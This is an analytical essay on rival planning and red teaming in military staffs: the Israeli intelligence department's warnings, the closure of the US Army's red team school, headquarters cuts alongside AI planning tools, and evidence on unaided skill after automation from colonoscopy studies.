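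On this evidence, the warnings' vagueness probably best explains why nobody ordered an alert, but it doesn't explain why nobody used them as a reason to check. The department's reputation and lack of authority seem more important there. One case isn't enough to separate their effects, since a department that people discount soon loses authority as well.

### Independence without influence

The department had a good deal of independence. Its head rejected his own organisation's main assumption in front of his superior. But an independent opinion has influence only if it changes a decision or makes somebody check a fact, and nothing in the published account shows that any reader had to answer him. Kuperwasser notes that an "other opinion" paper would have reached senior levels and required a response, but nobody wrote such a paper.

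The dispute over the dismissal of Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, the Gaza Division's intelligence officer at the time of the attack, shows that an organisation can schedule a discussion of dissenting views without hearing them. Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* describes court papers released in October 2026. Amidror says that he ordered the search that found the Hamas exercises and arranged a discussion to challenge the prevailing view. But he did not invite the Unit 8200 officer who had raised the alarm, and he acknowledges that he set the discussion for after the autumn holidays. Hamas attacked on the last of those holidays. Amidror argues that the army is punishing him for wider failures, while the army cites serious errors before and during the attack, according to Ganot (2026), in *'Targeted killing'*. The court rejected his petition.

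### From intelligence assessments to plans

The department judged what an enemy would do, whereas a planning staff decides what its own side will do. Some of the department's problems are therefore milder for someone who writes a rival plan. A commander can ignore a warning by carrying on as before, but he has to choose a plan before an operation, and a rival plan is part of that choice. He can also use the rival plan without believing a prediction, by comparing the two plans and taking the better one. A plan has to state who does what, where and when, so it can hardly be as vague as "soon".

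If a headquarters requires a human alternative to every machine plan, the commander will learn that somebody writes one whether or not it has merit, and he will discount it much as the Israeli leaders may have discounted the department's notes. A staff could reduce this problem by letting its parallel cell report when the machine's plan is the best it can find. The commander would then have a reason to pay attention when the cell proposes an alternative.

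The case applies most directly to the intelligence work within planning. In the river example, every option for seizing the bridge assumes that the enemy will leave it standing. An officer who doubts this is in the position of the department's head. She needs the authority to make somebody answer her, ideally by sending a drone to look for explosives, and she should say what the drone would see if she were right. She has a better chance of success than he had, because the check takes an hour and the commander must decide by a fixed time.

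The case is less relevant to parts of planning other than intelligence. Some Israeli commanders wanted the department to examine the army's own side too, but according to INSS its work narrowed back to intelligence. The case therefore offers no evidence on how a permanent dissenter would fare when criticizing a commander's own plan, which may be more personal than an estimate of the enemy.

Kuperwasser wants to use AI for part of this work. He thinks it could have kept the Jericho Wall plan in the organisation's memory, pointed out contradictions between reports and the accepted view, and listed possibilities that human analysts had suppressed. The memory problem was real, since the chief of staff first heard of the plan two weeks into the war, according to Ynetnews. But if a machine had flagged the plan in September 2023, its warning would have gone to the same people who already had the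 department's notes. Numa is warier of technology. In Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened*, he says he was shocked that serious people had believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture behind it. An analyst who reads only a transcript may not notice that the speaker sounded like a man preparing to leave home.

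## The US Army's red team school and its closure

The US Army trained officers to dissent and spread them across its headquarters, whereas Israel gave that job to one small department. The Army's school for these officers, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS), ran at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, from 2004 to 2021. In 2020 the Army decided to close it, two years before ChatGPT made language models widely known, so AI planners can't have been the reason.

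The school trained officers mainly to challenge their own side's plans. American forces usually call a group that does this a red team, and use "red cell" for officers who play the enemy in a war game. American headquarters have largely kept their red cells but lost most of their red teams.

### Why the Army wanted critics

Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, traces the school to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Planners had overestimated the Iraqi security forces, underestimated sectarian violence, and failed to foresee that purging members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party could feed an insurgency. Gerber is a RAND researcher who served on the red team of US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, in 2012 and 2013.

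Bryce Hoffman, a business writer, graduated from the school in 2015 and now sells red team training. His article *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (Red Team Thinking, 2020) describes the Army's own diagnosis, in which a lessons-learned team at the Pentagon blamed unchallenged assumptions, a tendency to ignore contrary evidence, and arrogance from past success. Hoffman says the school's name was meant to hide its purpose from adversaries.

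The name also fitted the teaching. Greg Fontenot, the retired colonel who directed the school, said in *Red Team U. creates critical thinkers* (2007) that students "learn to escape the gravitational pull of Western military thought". The U.S. Army's *Red Team Education and Training* (2014) still presented the school largely as a way to teach cultural empathy. This emphasis suited an army fighting insurgents but became a weakness when the Army turned to other enemies.

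### Courses and graduates

In 2012, UFMCS offered four courses. The full course for red team leaders took 18 weeks, ran twice a year and was open mainly to majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels. Students studied non-Western theory, world religions and critical thinking, and spent a week on a practical problem. A nine-week version ran every quarter and gave priority to units about to deploy. A six-week course for team members also ran quarterly and covered less theory, and a two-week course served organisations without a red team.

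Public accounts don't give a total number of graduates. Eleven students finished the leader course in 2007, and Hoffman's class in 2015 had twelve officers besides him. If classes of about twelve were normal, which is a guess from these two, the ten courses a year that led to a formal qualification would have produced about 120 graduates each year.

A UFMCS brochure (2019) places red teams on the commander's special staff to challenge planning assumptions, conduct independent analysis, examine courses of action and identify vulnerabilities. Most red teams worked in large headquarters. *Red Team plays devil's advocate for Army plans* (Hiatt, 2010) describes the one at the American headquarters in Iraq. Its leader, a lieutenant colonel, said the team worked with the planners and challenged their assumptions.

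### Three techniques at the river

Hoffman's class learned dozens of techniques, including the PreMortem that the staff at Fort Leavenworth had insisted on repeating in 2003. The leader tells the planners to imagine that the operation has ended in failure and asks each of them to explain why. In the river example, one officer writes that the enemy blew up the bridge, and another that the whole brigade got stuck on one road under artillery fire. A captain who wouldn't call the colonel's plan weak may find it easier to explain a failure that everyone has agreed to imagine. The exercise takes perhaps half an hour, but it doesn't produce an alternative plan.

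A check of key assumptions takes longer. The planners list what must be true for the plan to work, then ask how they know it, how old the information is, and what would happen if it were false. Gerber considers assumptions most dangerous when the whole plan depends on them but the evidence or argument for them is weak. One example is the belief that the enemy will leave the bridge standing. She adds that a war game may not expose such an assumption, because a plan can do well against the enemy's moves and still be wrong about supplies or allies.

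The technique most likely to produce a rival option is called "four ways of seeing". Planners write down how they see themselves and the enemy, and how the enemy sees itself and them. The brigade may see itself as fast and the enemy as preparing to withdraw. But the enemy may believe that it has set a good trap and that American tanks will always head for a highway bridge. If so, a feint in the town would hold its attention while the engineers work downstream.

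Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, illustrates this technique with the deception before the Normandy landings in 1944, when the Allies used a fictitious army group to persuade German commanders to expect the main attack near Calais. The deception shows how useful it is to know what an enemy expects. But Allied planners carried it out about sixty years before the school existed, so it is not evidence that the school's training works.

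### Did red teams change plans?

The most detailed study is *MEB and MEB Red Teams* (Rega, 2013), by a Marine major who had spent three years on red teams. Rega rated five red teams on three conditions. Integration meant that the headquarters had processes for using the team's views, interaction meant that the team worked regularly with other staff sections, and independence meant freedom from the people whose work the team questioned.

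| Team | Where it sat | Integration | Interaction | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd Marine Aircraft Wing, Iraq, 2004–05 | Under the commanding general | High | Moderate | High |
| Regional Command Southwest, Afghanistan, 2011–12 | In the plans section | Moderate | High | Low |
| 2nd Marine Aircraft Wing (Forward), Afghanistan, 2011 | Under the chief of staff | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
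| Coalition headquarters in Kabul, 2011–12 | Under the intelligence officer | Moderate | Low | Low |
| NATO alternative analysis (expected ratings) | Inside planning groups | Moderate | High | Low |

No team scored high on all three. The planners' own red team could raise doubts while a plan was still a rough idea, which Rega considers much easier than criticizing a finished set of slides. But it was three levels below the commanding general, and its objections had to pass through the officers in between. The team in Iraq had fifteen members and briefed its general, James Amos, every day. Amos strongly supported red teams, and Rega concedes that the arrangement works less well under a commander who doesn't.

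Rega's evidence of results is weaker. The Kabul team judged its success by whether other officers had started using its phrases, and never saw what happened to its papers. He had served on the southwestern team he was rating. He describes papers, studies and briefings that he thinks influenced how staffs saw their problems, but he doesn't identify a plan that a commander dropped because of one.

Gerber gives two examples of plans that didn't change after her team challenged their assumptions. In 2013, Central Command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from power after the international mission ended, and that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would soon fall. The planners acknowledged the other possibilities but had no order to write plans for them, no incentive to add work, and no duty to show them to the decision makers. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad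 stayed in power until December 2024. The team was right both times, but Gerber is describing her own team and doesn't mention any challenges that proved mistaken.

A red team's report to the American command in Iraq had a similar reception in August 2005. It warned that the existing strategy would leave behind Iraqi forces unable to defeat the insurgency, and proposed securing selected areas and expanding from them. The journalist Michael Gordon later presented it as a missed chance to shorten the war. In Small Wars Journal's *About That Red Team Report* (2012), General George Casey, who had ordered the review, calls that wishful thinking and says the report was one of many inputs. He may well be right, but a commander would probably say much the same about good advice he had set aside.

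Another red team study did eventually influence a command's actions. *A Crisis of Trust and Cultural Incompatibility* drew on hundreds of interviews with Afghan and American service members about how they saw each other. According to TIME, the study came out in May 2011, and officials declassified it and then classified it again. The command accepted its warning only after a run of killings of coalition troops by their Afghan partners in August 2012. The study then became central to the American response, as *Previously rejected report is now key to US effort to curb insider killings in Afghanistan* recounts.

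Gerber would require commanders to hear the red team's findings and planners to explain in writing why they had set them aside. American intelligence agencies have worked under a similar rule since 2015, when a revised directive required their reports to identify core assumptions and present credible alternatives. Requiring written explanations would also suit a staff with an AI planner, because a written reason for keeping an assumption shows whether anyone examined it or just copied it from the AI's draft.

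### Two and a half million dollars

In October 2020 the school's director, Mark French, told Hoffman that the Army would stop funding the school from 1 October 2021 and use its $2.5 million "for other priorities". French said that the Army and the wider Defense Department would then be unable to train red teamers, and that the school had no chances left to get the decision reversed.

His statement doesn't name the priorities. Coffee or Die Magazine reported the decision alongside the closure of two other Army organisations, the Asymmetric Warfare Group and the Rapid Equipping Force. The Army said it was closing those two to focus people and money on Russia and China. That same week, the Pentagon announced a contract for hypersonic weapons research worth $20 million a year, eight times the school's budget.

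Steven Bucci, a former Special Forces officer then at the Heritage Foundation, called the closure "shortsighted" and said the Army should rebalance rather than discard what it had learned in small wars. Hoffman blamed President Trump's dislike of being challenged and the diversion of Pentagon money to a border wall. Politics may have played a part, but the funding ended eight months into the next administration, which did not save the school. The Army had also closed the red team at its headquarters in 2011, under President Obama.

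A better explanation is probably that the school had become tied to a kind of war the Army was no longer preparing for. Lieutenant Colonel Brendan Mulvaney, who led the Marine Commandant's red team, warned of this danger in Armed Forces Journal's *Don't box in the red team* (2012). He argued that red teams could never become real experts on foreign cultures, that ordinary analysts would in time learn their tools, and that the staff would absorb red teams that did nothing else. He thought they were valuable because they were free to challenge their own command. In August 2026, Garri Hendell similarly wrote in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, that support fell as the Army returned to preparing for large-scale combat. But staffs planning a tank battle also make assumptions, as the river crossing shows.

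One graduate has since changed his mind about the school. In *On Red Team's Closure*, written five years afterwards, he calls the decision to close it "100% justified". He says the methods often slowed decisions and needed long facilitated sessions that busy leaders didn't have time for. He would have kept about a fifth of the programme. Even Hoffman admits that the training was too long for some commands.

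The graduate also argues that language models can now produce dozens of red team criticisms in minutes, so judgement is the scarce skill. Nobody could have made that argument in 2020. More criticisms also would not have helped at Central Command, where the red team had already produced the alternatives but the planners had no process for using them. He is probably right that judgement is scarce, but officers need practice to acquire it, and the school had given them up to 18 weeks of practice.

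### What remains in 2026

The Marine Corps went further than the Army on paper. As Commandant in 2010, Amos ordered red teams for every Marine expeditionary force and brigade, and a later bulletin, reported by Inside Defense, formally established them. According to a book review in War on the Rocks, he met persistent resistance inside the Corps. The Marines closed their red team school at Quantico, Virginia, around 2018, by Hoffman's account. Rega had warned in 2013 that Marine red teaming was "doomed to fail" without doctrine. The Marines did write some doctrine, and Oren counts 61 mentions of red teaming in their planning manual, against 10 in the Army's manual of more than 400 pages, though these counts don't show whether anyone still does red teaming.

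The Army kept red team posts after its school closed. In September 2024, three years after the funding ended, Oren found 235 positions across the active Army, National Guard and Reserve that called for a red team qualification. If officers stay in a post for three years, filling all 235 takes about 78 newly qualified people a year, or fewer if some graduates return for a second tour, but the school was no longer producing any. A year later the Army removed the designated posts from its divisions as a small part of wider cuts to headquarters. Hendell thinks the practice may continue informally in some units.

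Elsewhere, many of the large regional commands kept cells that play the enemy but gave up their standing red teams, according to Gerber. Oren reports that special operations forces and cyber units still teach their own kinds of red teaming, and that the Navy is building an organisation called the Navy Red Enterprise. Naval intelligence leads that organisation, so it may do more to portray the enemy than to question American plans.

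The evidence on British and NATO forces is older. Two of the five members of the red team in southwestern Afghanistan were British officers, so Britain had people doing this work in 2011. NATO chose the name "alternative analysis" partly to avoid confusion with people who play the enemy. It lacked the posts for permanent teams and planned to give ordinary staff officers a one-week course, after which they would lead planning groups in using the techniques. Rega feared that this would produce facilitators "who know next to nothing". His account dates from 2013, before the scheme was fully running, so it isn't evidence of what NATO staffs can do now.

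Other forces may still be most likely to adopt NATO's solution, because it needs no extra people. Gerber suggests as little as two hours of red team training for new planners, with permanent teams only at commands that plan continuously for major wars. Oren wants the Army to reopen the school and attach the qualification to existing posts, such as plans or operations officer, so it wouldn't need new ones. But these officers already have full-time jobs, and under a deadline they will put finishing the plan ahead of criticizing it.

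Oren also doubts that AI could replace red teams. He cites a Marine Corps Reserve trial, published in 2023, in which ChatGPT played the red side in a war game. Its moves looked impressive at first but didn't add up to a coherent strategy. Models have improved so much since then that the trial is weak evidence about current ones. Cheap criticism from machines will make it harder to justify spending $2.5 million and several months of a major's time. AI may therefore help to keep the school closed, although the original reasons for closing it were money, a change of enemy and impatience with slow methods. Restricting what AI planners may do would not bring back the people the school used to train.

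## Headquarters cuts and the officers left to plan

A staff can write a rival option only if some of its officers have time. Since 2025 the US Army has cut headquarters posts, begun to shrink several officer specialties, including its strategists, and ordered the use of AI in its larger command posts. Officials have mainly cited savings and the need to fill combat units to justify the cuts, and have rarely cited AI. Some analysts now argue, however, that AI should allow much smaller headquarters.

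### What the Army cut, and why

On 30 April 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Army to restructure. The next day, the Army secretary and the chief of staff announced the Army Transformation Initiative in *Letter to the Force* (Driscoll and George, 2025). They wrote that every role must "sharpen the spear or be cut away". They eliminated 1,000 staff posts at the Army's top headquarters, merged several large commands and promised fewer generals.

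Driscoll and George put AI in a different part of the letter, next to long-range missiles and a new tank, as a way for command posts to decide faster. Hegseth's directive required AI-driven command and control at theatre, corps and division headquarters by 2027. But *Hegseth tasks Army to transform to leaner, more lethal force* (Collins, 2025) reports that Driscoll cited "bloat" and inefficiencies when he explained the headquarters cuts. The Congressional Research Service's *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organizational Proposals* (2025) also lists the job cuts and the AI order as separate measures, and includes measures of effectiveness among the issues Congress might raise.

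Another reason to shrink a headquarters is to help it survive drones and long-range missiles. Driscoll and George begin their letter by describing a battlefield full of sensors and cheap autonomous weapons. But this threat doesn't explain why they cut 1,000 office jobs far from any front.

The Army's other recent cuts follow the same pattern.

| Cut | Size | Reason the Army gave |
|---|---|---|
| Force structure, February 2024 | Thousands of posts, mostly already empty | Reshaping the Army for future wars |
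| Army headquarters, May 2025 | 1,000 staff posts | Filling combat units, removing "bloat" |
| Acquisition workforce, 2025–26 | 10 per cent | Lower fixed costs, more money for new equipment |
| Officer specialties, February 2026 | Not disclosed | Matching officers to a more technical environment |

The 2024 round, which Baldor (2024) describes in *Army to slash thousands of jobs in major revamp for future wars*, probably did the staffs little harm because most of the posts were empty. The later rounds removed people. DVIDS's *Rebuilding the Army Acquisition Workforce for Speed, Agility and Results* acknowledges that many senior experts left and that losses among those who buy the Army's equipment were uneven, leaving some areas critically short of talent and others with more people than they needed. One would expect this when an organisation shrinks by asking for volunteers to leave, since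 the people with the best prospects elsewhere are often the first to accept.

The Pentagon also eliminated roughly 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, about a tenth of the total, according to *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (Noury, 2026). If the Pentagon did not assess the effects, the number of those civilians who had helped a headquarters plan is unknown.

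### Strategists and simulation officers

The cuts of February 2026 are the most relevant to planning. Military Times reported that the Army would shrink five officer specialties: force management, acquisition, simulation, strategy and marketing. Together they contain "a couple thousand" officers, according to Brigadier General Gregory Johnson, the Army's director of personnel management. He would not say how many posts would be cut, but unnamed sources said that some of the specialties might shrink by half.

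Johnson described the change as a rebalancing and "not a forced reduction at all". Officers have three years to switch specialty, move to another service or retire if they are eligible. The review behind the decision was the first of its kind since the early 2000s. Space operations and operations research will grow, and Johnson mentioned AI skills as a reason for expanding operations research. He did not claim that software would do the strategists' work.

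The choice still affects a staff's ability to develop rival options. Strategists learn to ask what a campaign is for, and such questions expose bad problem statements. Simulation officers know how the Army's computer war games work and what those games leave out. If an AI planner supports its options with thousands of simulated battles, a headquarters needs somebody who can tell whether the simulations allowed for the enemy blowing up a bridge, for example. Operations research officers could do some of this work, and the Army may be counting on them.

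### Where AI does replace staff work

The Army has also begun to automate headquarters work without announcing cuts as a result. Federal News Network's *Army's Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (2026) describes tools to help senior leaders test budget choices, such as how changing the number of soldiers would affect the munitions the Army can buy. People now do that analysis by hand, and it can take weeks. The stated aims are faster decisions and less mental load, and the savings officials cite come from retiring old computer systems.

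Army Cyber Command has gone further and mapped out an entire cyber protection team of AI agents. People check the agents' work every day. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October 2026 that the agents strengthen his workforce and don't replace it, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He may mean it, but a commander with a working team of agents will find it hard to defend every post on the human team in the next round of cuts.

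Park and his colleagues cite shrinking armies as one reason for their South Korean proposal to automate planning. American divisions, which have already lost their designated red team posts, could also run short of planners if further cuts reach them before the AI-driven command and control due by 2027 works reliably. The smaller staffs would then have to plan without the tools, and a parallel planning cell would be an obvious cut.

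### The case for a smaller staff

Large headquarters are slow and easy to find. Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) opens with an image of a brigade's electronic emissions during training in California, in which the command posts glow bright red. An enemy with the right sensors could target them. A small staff needs fewer radios, vehicles and generators, so it is easier to hide and move, and its officers are more likely to survive and write a plan to rival the AI's.

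The fullest proposal comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) argue that officers of Napoleon's time would recognise today's staff, with its separate sections for personnel, intelligence, operations and supply. Staffs have grown by adding sections, each of which has to coordinate with the others. Jensen and Strohmeyer suggest three replacements for this structure, each with fewer people and many AI agents.

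- **Networked Staff.** The sections survive, but each is a small team working with its own agent. The intelligence team and its agent work out what the enemy might do. The agent then passes the result straight to the artillery agent, which picks target areas and checks them against the stock of shells. People review what the agents infer before it reaches the commander.
- **Relational Staff.** Clusters of agents each run a whole planning cycle in seconds, without staff officers in between. The commander, or a few people close to him, gives each cluster a different idea and chooses among the results. In their example, one cluster works out a defence that channels the enemy into artillery fire, and another works out an early strike to disrupt his attack.
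- **Adaptive Staff.** A small staff works with a planning agent, while other agents check its plans against supplies, readiness and the likely enemy approaches and send back corrections.

The Relational Staff has the fewest people but may be the best of the three at producing rival options. A person supplies the main ideas and has to think of at least two before the machines start work. However, the clusters would probably share data and perhaps the same underlying model, and no one else is left on the staff to propose a third idea. Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that a commander without enough experience and judgement will struggle to ask the right questions. The Adaptive Staff is the hardest to reconcile with independent options because people and agents continuously revise the same plan.

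### How the three designs were scored

Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend the Adaptive Staff, mostly because three chatbots' answers favored it. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini material on the three designs, on staff history and on Chinese doctrine, and asked how each staff would cope with a Chinese blockade, a missile campaign and a landing. Officers then discussed the answers in three workshops, averaging ten participants each. The chatbots also scored the designs, apparently out of five.

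| Scenario | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Missile campaign | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall, as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

The overall figures for the Networked and Relational Staffs are the averages of their three scenario scores. The Adaptive Staff's scenario scores average 4.23, not 4.39, so one of its published numbers is probably wrong. With an average of 4.23, the Adaptive Staff still comes first overall, but by a smaller margin.

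A more serious problem is that the scores are chatbots' opinions of hypothetical organisations. The differences were statistically significant, but with 90 scores per design from three chatbots, that mainly shows the chatbots were consistent. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts would be, because models from different companies tend to share errors. The scores cover only the new designs, so they can't support the report's claim that smaller staffs produced more viable options faster than existing ones. Jensen and Strohmeyer also don't give a headcount for any design, which a personnel officer would need.

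*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* calls its results "only illustrative" and mainly urges the Pentagon to run real experiments, which is sensible. But some of those involved have an interest in the answer. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, the company building Thunderforge, and the researchers used its Donovan platform. The Pentagon's AI office paid for the study, according to CSIS's summary page, and CSIS's *Futures Lab* page lists Scale AI among the supporters of the programme that produced it.

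Jensen and Strohmeyer also raise a good argument against their proposal. They recall the old saying that plans are worthless but planning is priceless, and concede that a staff that uses agents risks losing what it gains from the painful work of planning.

### Twenty people for the work of two thousand

The 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and is widely seen as the most efficient in American history.

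The saving is probably large, because the software took over a lot of tedious work that soldiers otherwise do by hand. It picks out images for analysts to review and carries each request from the analyst to the person who approves the strike and then to the unit that fires. But Probasco relies on unattributed interviews and one development exercise that her team attended. She does not say how anyone measured the two cells' performance, and one cell worked in a war while the other worked in exercises. The 2,000 may include people who supported the Iraq cell from elsewhere, whereas the 20 do not include the staff of at least 21 companies that worked on the software. The corps's deputy commander gave the system a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

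Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence of how many planners a headquarters needs. Army leaders hope that firing units will use Maven to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss, which would give each of 20 people 72 seconds per decision. These decisions resemble one another, so software that speeds up each one saves a lot of labour. But a brigade crosses the river only once, and the hard part of planning the crossing is noticing the bend downstream. A hundredfold saving on images and paperwork doesn't reduce the number of people who need to look at the map and think.

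A corps that needs far fewer people for targeting could also help planning by moving four of those it frees into a parallel cell, and its staff would still be much smaller than before. However, the Army's current policy is to use the posts it saves to fill combat units.

### Cutting the producers and keeping the challengers

In an October 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Richards and Arrington offer a rule for deciding whom to cut. Staffs exist, they argue, because no commander can absorb everything he needs to know, so each section holds part of the information and turns it into a judgement for him. AI now does much of the work between the information and the judgement. They would therefore shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, beginning with the running estimates and briefing slides, and largely keep the part that coordinates the information and takes responsibility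 for it. Cuts should fall "lightest on the people with the expertise to challenge it".

Richards and Arrington also warn against cutting posts in direct proportion to the hours saved. If software does 60 per cent of a section's work, the remaining 40 per cent is harder than average, because it is the work the software could not do, and it needs experienced officers. A personnel office that cut 60 per cent of the section could easily lose the officers who can do it. They want the Pentagon to try their rule in one pilot headquarters first.

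They acknowledge that their smaller staff has less depth if a network link fails or a section chief dies during a crisis. An enemy could also feed the software decoys and false radio signals, and the headquarters would then work very efficiently from false information. They point out that Chinese procurement documents present AI decision aids partly as a remedy for weak officers, which they think makes Chinese headquarters a good target for deception.

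The rule is better than an equal cut across all sections, but the people who produce information are often the ones who can challenge it. The highest grade of independence therefore depends on the work that Richards and Arrington would cut first. In the river example, the officer can doubt the ninety-minute figure for the enemy reserve because she has been reading the reports and keeping the estimate. If software kept the estimate, she could still question the machine's reasoning, but she would have no picture of her own to compare with it.

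Cutting junior officers also threatens the supply of experienced ones. A major who can spot a bad estimate has usually spent years as a lieutenant and captain writing estimates and making mistakes in them. A headquarters that cuts the junior officers who write estimates could go a decade without noticing the loss.

Their challengers also mostly question machine-written plans. Richards and Arrington say that the officer's job shifts from building the analysis to questioning it, and they admit that reviewing a polished recommendation is a very different mental task from writing one. A staff organised this way would have good critics but might have nobody whose job was to write the plan for the crossing at the bend.

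Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, draws a similar line for the officers who handle papers and briefings at the Pentagon. He divides their work into five stages: receiving a requirement, assigning it, analysing it, producing something and following it through. Framing the problem is part of the analysis. He warns that too much automation weakens critical thinking and that uneven automation leaves teams working at very different speeds. A parallel cell planning by hand would be slower than the sections around it, which would have to wait for its answer, and the chief of staff would see it as the cause of the delay.

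### Two games at the Army War College

There is little evidence from actual staffs using these tools. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two events at the US Army War College in July 2025, both using Scale AI's Donovan running GPT-4o. In one, a war game set in the Pacific, instructors at first discouraged a team from using the AI. As soon as the team had permission, it asked the AI for solutions. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed the flaw thirty minutes into play, but one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change the plan.

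The team had some time to think before it used the AI, but there is no mention of it writing its own plan, which may be why the wait did not protect it. A written plan would at least have given the doubters something to compare with the AI's. The case also shows that people can find a flaw and still defer, so a smaller staff needs people willing to act on flaws as well as people able to find them.

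The other event involved the kind of officer the Army is now cutting. Students on the basic course for Army strategists had to advise on the American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they did not simply copy it. But the lead facilitator noticed that neither they nor the AI had raised the question of Taiwan, which the scenario didn't mention.

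Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can't reason about things they have no precedent for. The case can't establish that, since the students also missed Taiwan, and models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o. It is a clearer example of a staff and a model missing the same thing because they worked from the same material. The person who noticed the omission had watched earlier classes and remembered what they had written. A headquarters that cuts its older officers to save money will have fewer people with that kind of memory.

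Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that both stories are anecdotes. They think agents do not yet justify a major reorganisation of staffs, and they advise planners to spend time thinking about a problem before consulting an AI.

### What a parallel cell costs a smaller staff

Independent planning takes up a larger share of a staff's time as the staff shrinks, because a parallel cell needs about the same number of hours whatever the size of the headquarters. Suppose a staff has twelve planners, each with 16 working hours before the deadline, for a total of 192 hours. A parallel cell of four people working for eight hours uses 32 hours, or 17 per cent of the total. If the headquarters loses half its planners, the total falls to 96 hours, and the same cell uses 33 per cent.

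The disruption is greater than the percentages suggest. While the cell is working, the staff of twelve has eight people left for the main plan and the staff of six has two.

Defenders of the cuts would reply that AI makes up for the lost hours. Suppose the twelve planners used all their time, 160 hours on the main plan and 32 on the cell. Six planners running the same cell would have only 64 hours left for the main plan, so the software would have to cut that work by 60 per cent. The more generous version of the vendor's claim for Thunderforge is a 36 per cent saving, which would still leave about 102 hours of work on the main plan. Six planners have only 96 hours in total, even without a parallel cell.

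Nine planners have 144 hours, enough for the main plan and the parallel cell, which together need about 134. Checking the software's work against the original order would add 16 hours, bringing the total to about 150 and the number of planners needed to ten. On these assumptions, the headquarters could give up two of its twelve posts and keep the cell. The software at Nellis produced plans in under a minute, so savings well above 36 per cent are possible, at least in drafting. But the headquarters should measure the savings with its own staff before it gives up the posts.

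Independent planning that takes less staff time survives deeper cuts. Two officers planning separately for four hours each use eight staff hours, which is 4 per cent of the larger staff's time and 8 per cent of the smaller one's. They can produce a sketch and a list of assumptions, but not a plan with checked timings.

A cell needs the right people as well as enough hours. A useful one would include planners for manoeuvre, intelligence, artillery and supply. A staff of twelve might have two or three of each, but a staff of six probably has one intelligence planner, who would have to work on both plans and would bring the same estimate of the enemy reserve to each. The cell could then work its eight scheduled hours and still repeat the main plan's mistake. A headquarters deciding how many posts AI has made unnecessary would do well to count its intelligence planners separately and keep at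 least two.

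## Unaided skill after automation: colonoscopy, flying and staff work

A headquarters with two intelligence planners has a second opinion on the enemy only if both can still make an estimate without software. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how well staff officers planned unaided before and after they began using language models. The nearest evidence comes from doctors who look for precancerous growths during colonoscopies, from airline pilots, and from students and novice programmers. The results for doctors conflict. The pilots struggled mainly with the tasks that most resemble planning, and several experiments found harm to learners.

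### Four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. A common measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. AI tools now analyse the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that installed an AI tool at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the tool was on or off. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before installation and the three months after it, leaving out the first 100 at each centre while the doctors got used to the tool. The 19 endoscopists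 had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, although the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

AI may not have caused the fall. Randomly switching the tool on or off by date made examinations with and without AI comparable after installation, but it could not make the months before installation comparable with the months after. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on skill loss as a neglected risk of AI, mentions the random assignment and treats the fall as an effect of AI, which the design cannot establish.

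The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers detection, and more often men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. Workload is a more serious problem, because busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 in about the same length of time. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the tube, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important.

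In the months after installation, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI, a lower rate than the same doctors had achieved without it before. In randomised trials, such tools raise the rate by about 8 points. If the tool had helped that much in Poland and nothing else had changed, the rate with AI would have been about 36 per cent. Either this tool helped much less than usual, or something lowered detection whether it was on or off, perhaps a heavier workload or a change in how the doctors looked at the screen. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI's advantage in the trials may come partly from doctors getting worse without it.

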